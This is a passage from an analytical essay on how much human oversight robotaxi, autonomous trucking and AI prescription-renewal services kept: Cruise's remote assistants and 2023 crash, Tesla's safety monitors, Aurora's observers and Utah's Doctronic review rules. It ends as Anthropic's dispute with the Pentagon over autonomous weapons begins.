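At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a safety driver, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars costs 10 to 13 cents a mile. Vogt saw no "huge cost benefit" in reducing the need for help further, and on these numbers he was right. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* likewise argues that asking for help a few times an hour is not about safety and does not hurt commercial viability.

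Counting the rest of the staff raises the cost. If Cruise's cars drove as far each week as Waymo's did in early 2026, 1.5 workers per car at the same wage would cost about $1.35 a mile, compared with $2 for a safety driver. Removing the driver would therefore have saved Cruise only about a third of the driver's cost, at least until the fleet grew.

The staffing also affected whether the cars could fairly be called driverless. Cruise's spokesperson said that assistants gave the cars "wayfinding intel" and did not control them. One former assistant told Mathews that a man sat on the hood while she was trying to move the car, but it is unclear how much of the moving she did herself. Teague, in *Shocker*, found human help unsurprising because the cars were technically still in testing. But the car in the October crash was operating under a deployment permit, and Cruise had been charging passengers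 for more than a year.

### The crash on 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

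Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced this second movement to the car's software. The software had lost accurate track of the woman and classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stopped only when the trapped woman's resistance made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

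Nothing in the published evidence suggests that remote assistants caused any of this. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when the dragging had already begun. Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that assistants were connected while the car moved, but that it moved on its own and they gave input only after its final stop. Cruise's chief operating officer had written to colleagues that the car moved "before RA connection", meaning remote assistance, according to Luu's notes on the investigation. The two Cruise accounts differ about when assistants connected, but in both the car moved without human input.

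The remote assistants' assessment of the crash could not have caused the car to pull over, because nobody in Arizona could have assessed it in a twentieth of a second. Yet in notes for a meeting with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, Cruise proposed explaining that remote assistance had characterized the crash as a "minor collision", so that pulling over was the designed response. According to an employee's interview notes, one assistant saw the woman thrown onto the hood and heard "the bumps". What the assistants saw is less certain than the timing, because Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran the investigation, never managed to interview them.

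Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the assistants before moving. He suspects Cruise made its cars quick to clear the road because the city had complained so much about stalled robotaxis. The car did not wait for any of the assistants, so having ten times as many would have made no difference.

Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact too. Exponent judged that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. But the dragging lasted about seven seconds, long enough for someone at the wheel to brake.

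### What regulators heard

The next day Cruise showed officials a video of the crash over a connection that kept failing, and waited for questions. In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees had known since that morning. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead. Neither the DMV nor the law firm based its conclusions on how many remote staff Cruise had.

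An NHTSA official asked whether the remote assistants could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and whether the sensors could as well. A Cruise engineer said yes to both. Exponent later found that the system had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but had never classified or tracked them, so the engineer overstated what the sensors could do.

Cruise also failed to use what its assistants knew. According to the investigation Cruise published, nobody interviewed them until 10 October. By then, the company had told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The delay doesn't excuse Cruise's silence toward regulators, because an engineer had worked out from the remote center's data by 3:45 a.m., hours before the meetings, that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

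### Doubts inside Cruise

"These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," one former Cruise employee told Mathews, citing cars that froze in intersections and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch and, in the early days, shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems. By 2023, people who worked there recalled, Vogt was focused on growth. One said he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". When safety staff asked after the crash whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer declined, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

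Unlike the doubters, the people who set staffing levels had high confidence in the cars, and the best evidence for that is the empty driver's seat. The large operations staff seems mostly normal for a small fleet that was expanding fast. Small fleets need more assistants per car, and a new city needs cleaners and recovery crews before it has many passengers. The request rate does show that Cruise expected its cars' software to be uncertain several times an hour. But Cruise's leaders were confident that the cars would avoid a serious crash, so the 1.5 workers per vehicle should not be read as a sign that they feared one.

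Their confidence went well beyond their evidence. Cruise had driven just over five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss per crash, removing the driver was justified only after about 12 million miles without such a crash. Mathews reports that Cruise's settlement with the woman was between $8 million and $12 million. The company's total losses from the crash and its handling were far greater, and included its permit, its chief executive and nearly a quarter of its workforce. Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and suspects that it did so for business and publicity. Cruise's repeated trouble with emergency vehicles before October supports his conclusion about the timing. His view of the motive is harder to check, since sincere overconfidence would have led to the same decision.

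### General Motors withdraws

On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after putting more than $10 billion into the company. It cited the considerable time and resources needed to expand the business and growing competition, and moved the work toward driver assistance in personal cars.

GM's reasons were financial, so the staffing figures would have been a better guide to them than to the crash, but still not a very good one. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, while all 600 operations workers, at $30 an hour, would have cost about $37 million a year, and the remote assistants about a sixth of that.

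## Tesla: safety monitors in Austin and their removal

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. The initial fleet had 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Each car carried a safety monitor, an employee who could stop the car. The monitors sat in the front passenger seat, so the driver's seat was empty from the first day. Tesla removed the monitors much more slowly than it had said it would, then expanded the service very quickly without them.

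### From the first empty car to the last monitor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said repeatedly in 2025 that rides without monitors would begin that year. In July he estimated that half the American population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). In December he announced tests with empty cars, but passengers still rode with a monitor.

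On 22 January 2026, Musk announced the first public rides with no monitor in the car. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving program, specified that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" among others that kept their monitors, and that the share of unsupervised vehicles would increase. A rider's video soon showed Tesla staff following in another car. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, wrote that Musk had been "quite literal" in saying that there was no monitor in the car.

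Electrek reported that for a while Tesla ran only one unmonitored car at a time, in a small part of its Austin service area. In April the company opened in Dallas and Houston without monitors, according to OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* (2026). By mid-May, CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) listed 39 unmonitored cars, 27 of them in Austin, where Tesla had 48 cars for riders. The figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines riders' reports with public records.

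Reports disagree about when Austin became fully unmonitored, mostly because some give the date of the first unmonitored ride. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), for example, gives 22 January as the day the robotaxis went driverless. The May count rules out complete removal before that month. In August, Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker, said that all 170 rides logged in Austin over two weeks, in 54 different cars, had no monitor, and that cars he had previously marked as supervised were now running without one (The Next Web, *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*). Early August 2026 is therefore the best estimate for complete removal.

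This is an estimate, because Tesla publishes no fleet data. If 2% of rides had still had a monitor, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding none in 170 randomly chosen rides. But the tracker's rides are not randomly chosen, because they depend on who uses its app. McKanna had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. Part of the sudden growth came from better counting. A week earlier, his site had shown only 28 active unmonitored cars across six markets. After revising his sources, he found nearly twice that number in Austin alone.

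Tesla's unmonitored mileage then grew. According to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, Tesla reported 380,000 unmonitored miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that in the week ending 18 October, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor and 558,000 across all cities. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that included miles with monitors. Motorhead puts the unmonitored total at nearly 2 million by the end of September. If all 10 million miles were unmonitored, Tesla would have needed to average almost 900,000 a week since then. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but well above its best week to mid-October.

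### Where the law required a human

In Texas, the monitors were Tesla's choice throughout. A 2017 state law lets automated cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo was already offering such rides in Austin when Tesla arrived. A second law, signed just before Tesla's launch, added a state permit for commercial driverless services, but neither law required a person in the car. The permit requirement took effect in 2026, and by that summer Tesla had registered 181 cars under it, according to EVWire.

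California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering driverless service to the public. When the first unmonitored rides began in Austin, Tesla had not applied for California's permit to test without a driver. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area therefore had an employee behind the wheel, who was legally the driver and used Tesla's software as an aid. In November 2026, Motorhead reported that Tesla still could not offer paid driverless rides in the state.

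The national share of Tesla's cars with a human at the wheel was a misleading measure of the company's confidence in its software. In the summer of 2026, Tesla had about 657 staffed cars in the Bay Area and, by McKanna's figures, roughly 84 unmonitored ones in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Nearly nine in ten of these cars were therefore staffed, for a reason unrelated to how well the software drove in Texas.

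Tesla never sought the permits that would have let it remove its drivers in California, and the law does not explain why. It may have avoided the permit process, which demands test data, because it doubted its software or because it dislikes disclosure. Tesla was the only operator to withhold every crash narrative from its public federal filings, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

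The Texas cities make a better comparison because the law was the same in all of them. In the spring of 2026, Tesla ran its cars in Dallas and Houston without monitors, while 21 of its 48 cars in Austin, the city it knew best, apparently still had them. This makes more sense if Tesla trusted its software on particular streets than if it had a single opinion of the software everywhere. The company had only 12 unmonitored cars outside Austin in May, so it could choose easy areas for them. A count of monitors therefore averages over Tesla's differing levels of confidence in different places.

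### A "fully autonomous" service with monitors

On 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, answered Senator Markey's questions about remote staff. She wrote that Tesla had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but her letter does not mention safety monitors. Monitors rode with the passengers for the service's first seven months. Most of the Austin cars probably still had one at the time of the letter, since Electrek (2026) found only a handful without one five days later.

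In Tesla's defense, the industry's standard definitions count a car as highly automated if its software is designed to do all the driving, including coming to a safe stop, without relying on a human. Someone in the passenger seat does not change what the software is designed to do. Tesla was also consistent about this with regulators. ArenaEV reports that moving the human out of the driver's seat put the Austin service in a higher category of automation, for which Tesla had to report crashes to NHTSA. Markey had asked about remote operators, so Steakley had no obligation to describe anyone else.

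But part of her answer makes sense only for a car with no employee in it. She wrote that operators can drive a car remotely so that Tesla doesn't have to wait for a first responder or a "field representative" to recover it. In most of the Austin fleet, a Tesla employee was already sitting in the front seat, so the letter described the service Tesla was trying to build as though it were already in place.

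Whether the service was autonomous in the technical sense depends on whether Tesla relied on the monitors, and the best evidence is its own conduct. Texas would have let Tesla launch without them, Musk had promised to remove them, and the shares rose by as much as 4% on the day it removed the first few. Tesla still went without that publicity for seven months, presumably because it thought the monitors were preventing problems, or at least might be.

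### Caution or need

Musk described the monitors in 2025 as an extra precaution for the first few months. That is believable, given what a single crash had done to Cruise and how little the monitors cost. A dozen of them, working 12 hours a day at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a safety driver, would cost about $1.6 million a year.

However, the little outside evidence from that summer suggests that the monitors were worth their wages even to a company that wasn't especially cautious. Fortune (2025) described a project in which volunteers logged the software's mistakes in their own Teslas and recorded one critical disengagement (roughly, a takeover for safety) every 340 miles. The robotaxis were believed to use newer software, though the volunteer Fortune interviewed thought the two versions performed about equally. At 15 miles an hour, a car takes nearly 23 hours to drive 340 miles,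 so a monitor paid $30 an hour would cost about $680 per critical mistake. If one such mistake in ten would otherwise have caused $7,000 of damage, and the monitor prevented all of it, the monitor would have saved an average of $700 per critical mistake, slightly more than the wage.

Hurd attributes the change by January to a software update. Earlier versions handed control to the driver when they encountered certain errors, but the new one kept trying to recover. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York without any human takeover, this feature activated twice and succeeded both times. He thinks this is probably why Tesla became more confident. The update also shows that developers can lower the intervention rate by programming the software to hand over control less often.

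Tesla's removal of monitors in January was weak evidence of its confidence in the system. One car driving 12 hours a day covers about 180 miles. At the crash rate Tesla had recorded with monitors, roughly one per 57,000 miles, it would crash about once in ten months. Tesla took on very little risk and got headlines around the world. By October it was taking on much more risk, and the absence of monitors was then some evidence of what the company expected.

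### From the seat to a following car to an office

A company can keep a human fallback after removing the person from the car. Tesla moved its safety monitors in Austin first to a following car and then, as far as outsiders can tell, to an office.

The following car is hard to explain as a way of preventing crashes. It needs a second vehicle and at least one employee, so it costs more than a monitor. Its occupants can't reach the taxi's controls, so they probably prevent fewer crashes, although Tesla has not said whether they could stop the taxi by radio. In the break-even rule, c went up and e went down. Hurd expected the arrangement to last as long as the software had limits, and joked that Tesla could afford it. But it let Tesla test how the taxi behaved with nobody inside while keeping help nearby, and it produced a video of an empty front seat. It is unclear how long the arrangement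 continued.

The remote operators have more power than their equivalents at Waymo, who only advise the car in normal service. Steakley's letter says that Tesla's operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, help when the car or a rider asks. They can change the car's path, reboot its systems, and nudge it forward or backward. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, taking over at 2 miles an hour or less and going no faster than 10. (Elsewhere the letter says that the car must be stationary first.)

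Remote operators are a real fallback, but they replace only part of what the monitors did. A monitor could stop a car travelling at 40 miles an hour before it hit something, while a remote operator, who may take over only at walking pace, can rescue a car that has already stopped. So when Tesla removed the monitors, it gave up most of its human protection against sudden mistakes and kept its protection against getting stuck. The letter is inconsistent about how much the remote operators matter. It states that the software drives safely "without the need for remote assistance", but also that the operators "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety".

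Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five federal reports of Tesla crashes that happened while an operator was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes such a crash.

Two of the five happened before Steakley's letter and before 22 January 2026, when Tesla's passengers still rode with monitors. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part, and Tesla did not answer that question. It also withheld how often operators step in, how many there are and how long they take to respond, citing trade secrets.

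Removing the monitors made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a person or the software was responsible for a mistake, because passengers could no longer see whether a monitor intervened. In August, a passenger in Austin filmed an unmonitored car as it crept toward a row of plastic posts, reversed, crept forward again and drove through them. The posts had been there since at least February 2024. The Next Web points out that nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator approved the maneuver, although it looks like a software failure.

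On 3 September, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal for a monitor to use, onto the streets of Austin, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). This was a much stronger signal of confidence than the January rides. Tesla can put a monitor back into an ordinary car overnight, but a Cybercab that needed a human driver would be close to worthless. The lack of controls also makes remote operators harder to do without, since a police officer can't get in and move a Cybercab that is blocking a road.

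### Crashes with and without monitors

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin between the launch and mid-January, over an estimated 800,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). For the period without monitors, Motorhead counts 24 crashes to the end of September. Three a month occurred from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Dividing these by the mileage that Tesla and Motorhead give produces the following rates:

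| Period | In the car | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | A monitor | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Late January to July 2026 | No monitor | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August and September 2026 | No monitor | 15 | 1.6 million | 107,000 |

Crashes rose in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but mileage rose faster, and the crash rate per mile fell by more than half. With counts this small, chance could account for a good part of that improvement. Crashes that Tesla reports late could also make the improvement smaller.

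All three rates are worse than the usual figures for human drivers. Fortune (2026) cites Tesla's own estimate of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver, and a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000. These comparisons probably favor human drivers, because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that a motorist would never mention to the police, and city streets produce more collisions per mile than highways. Even so, as Electrek fairly points out, the crashes in the first row happened with an employee in the car whose job was to prevent them.

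Crash rates without the monitors are not clearly higher. This could mean that a person in the passenger seat prevents few crashes, or that the software had improved enough by 2026 to make up for the monitors' removal. Tesla also chose where the first unmonitored cars could drive, which may have kept their crash rate down. The data can't separate these explanations.

The severity of the crashes is also uncertain. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says that Tesla first reported a collision in July 2025 as property damage only, then added in December that it had caused minor injuries and hospitalization. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unmonitored miles on the July 2026 earnings call. Motorhead counted about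 nine crashes, so the claim depends on the meaning of "notable", which Tesla has not defined.

Sources also conflict over Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief, the report shows no injuries in about 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes. Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. If both are accurate, Tesla must be excluding some injuries. One injury crash against nine expected would still be a good result, though, and would help explain why Tesla kept expanding while its cars were crashing roughly every 100,000 miles. Tesla was probably confident that its crashes would be minor, even if there were many.

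### Monitors and announcements as forecasts

A monitor in every car implies a forecast only if one assumes something like "the next few months will look like the present". That crude rule can be compared with three announcements from Tesla and Musk. In early 2026, Musk said at Davos that robotaxis would be "widespread" in the United States by the end of the year, and Tesla named seven new cities for the first half, according to the Electrek report from March. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Growth*, a vendor's blog post, also attributes a mileage target to the company.

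| Announcement | Staffing at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Americans covered by the end of 2025 | A monitor or driver in every car | Austin and the Bay Area, all rides staffed |
| Rides without monitors by the end of 2025 | A monitor in every Austin car | A few cars in January 2026, all of Austin around August |
| Seven new cities by mid-2026 | A few unmonitored cars | Five by early July, three of them with one to three cars each |
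| "Widespread" by the end of 2026 | A few unmonitored cars | Mostly Texas and Florida in early December |
| 450,000 unmonitored miles a week by the end of 2026 | An unmonitored fleet that seemed to be stalling | Passed by mid-October |

For 2025, the safety monitors were a much better guide than Musk's statements. Their presence in the passenger seat suggested that the service would still be small and supervised at the end of the year, and it was. The second row of the table is closer than it looks, because Musk missed his deadline by only three weeks. But anyone planning around the monitors' removal would have cared about when most rides went without them, which took until the summer, rather than when the first few did.

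In the second half of 2026, Tesla's statements were a better guide to the growth of unmonitored driving than its use of monitors was. As late as July, the unmonitored fleet appeared to outsiders to be stuck or even shrinking, with one report putting Austin at 17 cars, down from 25 in the spring. A forecast based on the monitors alone would have missed what followed, when total unmonitored mileage grew about fivefold in ten weeks. Tesla had said in July that this mileage had been growing at a double-digit weekly rate for months. At 15% a week, mileage roughly quadruples in ten weeks, but that growth is easy to overlook while the total is small.

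Measurements and short-range targets for something Tesla was already counting proved accurate, while Musk's predictions of how many people or places the service would soon reach were poor. A forecaster would have done best to treat the monitors as a reason to discount Musk's predictions in 2025, then rely on weekly mileage once the first cars ran without monitors. Since August 2026 there have been no monitors in Austin, and Tesla does not publish how many remote operators remain.

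## Humans required by agreement: Aurora's trucks, Utah's prescriptions and military AI

Waymo and Cruise largely chose their own staffing, as did Tesla in Texas. Other developers share that choice with a supplier, a regulator or a customer, so the fallback may reflect the doubts of whoever asked for it. A truck maker asked Aurora to put someone in the driver's seat. Utah makes doctors check the prescriptions that Doctronic's AI renews. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to keep humans in control of weapons that used its models, and the Pentagon would not promise to.

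### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora develops self-driving systems for freight trucks. On 1 May 2025 it announced that it was hauling commercial loads between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, although an observer sat in the back of the cab on some trips. Two weeks later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident the truck did not need anyone there, and cited 2.7 million tests.

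Neither company has said publicly which parts PACCAR meant. Urmson did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), and a PACCAR spokesman did not answer Transport Topics' questions for *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat*. The base vehicle is the truck without Aurora's sensors and software, so PACCAR's stated worry was about its own hardware. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) read the post as a sign that the companies disagreed about the need for a human. They may also have been estimating failure rates for different things.

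PACCAR may have been uneasy from the start. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* notes that the truck in the launch publicity was a Peterbilt, a PACCAR brand, with its logos masked.

The request is weak evidence even of PACCAR's beliefs. Aurora employed the observer, so PACCAR's c in the break-even rule was close to zero, and almost any chance of failure would have justified asking. PACCAR would also have gained little from publicity about driverless trucks, while a prototype part that failed and killed someone would have done it great harm.

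Aurora's agreement to carry observers is equally weak evidence of its confidence in its system, because it would have agreed whether it expected the system to fail every week or never. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a safety driver, an observer in a truck going 60 miles an hour costs 50 cents a mile. Aurora had launched with two trucks, and staffing both around the clock would cost about $530,000 a year. If it had refused, it might have lost its truck manufacturer.

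It is unclear what the observer could do in an emergency. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that Aurora's system would pull over by itself if necessary. FreightWaves called the humans "window dressing". Someone who never touches the controls can watch just as well from the back seat, so moving the observer to the driver's seat makes sense only if PACCAR thought the observer might brake after all, or wanted somebody at the wheel for appearances or to take the blame if something went wrong.

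A sceptic might suspect that Aurora had lost its nerve and that PACCAR was a convenient excuse. Axios noted that a co-founder had left for General Motors only days before. The better test is what Aurora does with a different truck. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to drop the observer in the second quarter, on new trucks built by another manufacturer, International. Whatever became of that timetable, the plan fits Urmson's account, since a company that doubted its own software would not expect a change of truck to cure it. (The new trucks were also due to carry newer Aurora hardware, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

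The plan also implies that the PACCAR trucks still had observers nine months after the request. That same month Gerardo Interiano, who runs Aurora's government relations, wrote to Senator Markey about the company's "driverless trucks" without mentioning anyone in the cab. Like Tesla, Aurora was answering a question about remote staff. Interiano wrote that those staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer will perform a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. An outsider who judged Aurora's confidence in its software by the number of people in its cabs would have been badly wrong.

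### Doctors behind Doctronic's renewals

On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that Utah would be the first state to evaluate "autonomous AI" for renewing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. The software then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

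The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires doctors to check every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it goes to a pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary from Stanford, gives the same figure. Medical Economics (2026) reported a much stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Under the contract, doctors review each decision afterward for the next 1,000 patients, then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase than the contract does, with a 10% sample.

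The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic's founders say they also left out all injectables. The remaining list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical board, objected to those in particular because they become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The state has since removed some drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

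It is unclear whether Doctronic or Utah asked for the doctors. The review plan is in Doctronic's proposal, which the contract makes binding. But the state had medical specialists vet the pilot before launch and adopted many of their suggestions, so the proposal may already have contained what Utah wanted. A second company, Legion Health, later got permission to renew some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes the same requirement that doctors review its first 250 requests. Two developers with different software and different drugs probably didn't choose 250 independently. The number looks like Utah's standard condition, or like something Legion copied because it had worked before, and in either case it doesn't measure how much either company trusts its system.

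Doctronic pays for the review, and patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics. For illustration, suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each case. The review then costs $5, and the company loses money on every renewal. Checking one case in ten would reduce the average cost to 50 cents per renewal. Running the pilot at a loss makes sense if Doctronic expects to reach the later phases, so its participation is some evidence of confidence, and probably better evidence than the doctors' involvement is of doubt. It is not strong evidence, because the pilot also brings publicity and introduces the company to regulators elsewhere.

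The reviewing doctors have protected the pilot as well as the patients. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). A developer in that position would want to keep its reviewers even if it thought they never caught anything.

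Liability is less settled. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy that covers the AI. The contract does not list insurance among the company's obligations, but it leaves patients free to sue. In the later phases, a doctor can be the named prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient, and the state agrees not to discipline that doctor for relying on the software. This is close to the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the doctor's name stays on the prescription while the state shields the doctor from some of the blame, though not from lawsuits. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, said that courts had not worked out who is liable for such errors, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

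### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose the doctors found no errors at all in 250 renewals. If the software makes an error with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By a statistical approximation called the rule of three, software that made no errors in 250 renewals could still have an error rate of 1.2%, or about one renewal in 84.

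| Reviews without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | about 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row matters because of the confusion over drug classes. Doctronic's list divides its drugs into at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over nine classes, each would get about 28, and 28 good decisions about blood thinners can't rule out a 10% error rate for them. The version Medical Economics reported would have required at least 2,250 reviews and given the 1.2% limit for each class separately.

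Rare, serious errors are even harder to detect. If one renewal in 10,000 would put somebody in hospital, there is a 97.5% chance that 250 reviews would include no such case. Aurora's road mileage was similarly limited. Its trucks had driven 6,000 miles with nobody at the wheel when PACCAR made its request, and even a perfect record over that distance excludes only failure rates worse than one per 2,000 miles, so Aurora's confidence must have rested almost entirely on its earlier testing.

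The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If doctors catch half of them, the limit for 250 reviews doubles to 2.4%. Doctronic's reviewers judge the information the software has collected, so they may well miss a problem it never asked about.

The actual reviews did show errors, if disagreement counts as error. In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

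The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because second doctors saw only the cases that a first doctor had declined to approve. They could restore the software's decision but never overturn one that the first doctor had approved. They sided with the software in about two thirds of those cases, which suggests that some of them would also have questioned renewals that the first doctors approved. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a more useful comparison. That is encouraging, but it also means that "error" lacks the firm definition that the rule of three requires. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

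If we treat the remaining 3% as errors and suppose that doctors reviewed 250 recommendations, the plausible range for the true error rate runs up to about 6%, five times the upper limit for a perfect record. Fierce Healthcare reports percentages and calls the sample small, but doesn't give the number of cases. Most of these disagreements were probably harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also cited Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the risk of the disagreements so far as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. It added that outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the software.

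The software passed 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals, or nearly 9% of all cases, unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state, in its published data sheet, called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was in no rush to see less of it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the earlier reviews will no longer describe the system in use, so strictly the count should start again.

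Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. In July Perrone had reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. At 250 patients in seven months, the pilot would have added little more than one patient a day, which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's description of repeat use as "off the charts". So either very few people used it, or it passed 250 patients and the state kept requiring doctors' approval. The state could do that because, under its April letter, the next phase depended on "consistent safety" as well as the patient count. The contract lists measures such as the rate of agreement between doctors and the software but sets no minimum for any of them.

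Doctronic's founders wrote, "We'll earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should," in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The ambition is reasonable, but nobody has published what would count as proof. Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. By October, the program had four companies, and two large local health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Doctronic's 12-month contract was due to expire that month unless the state granted the one extension allowed.

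### Anthropic's refusal

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it was the developer that insisted on keeping humans involved in weapons decisions. Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

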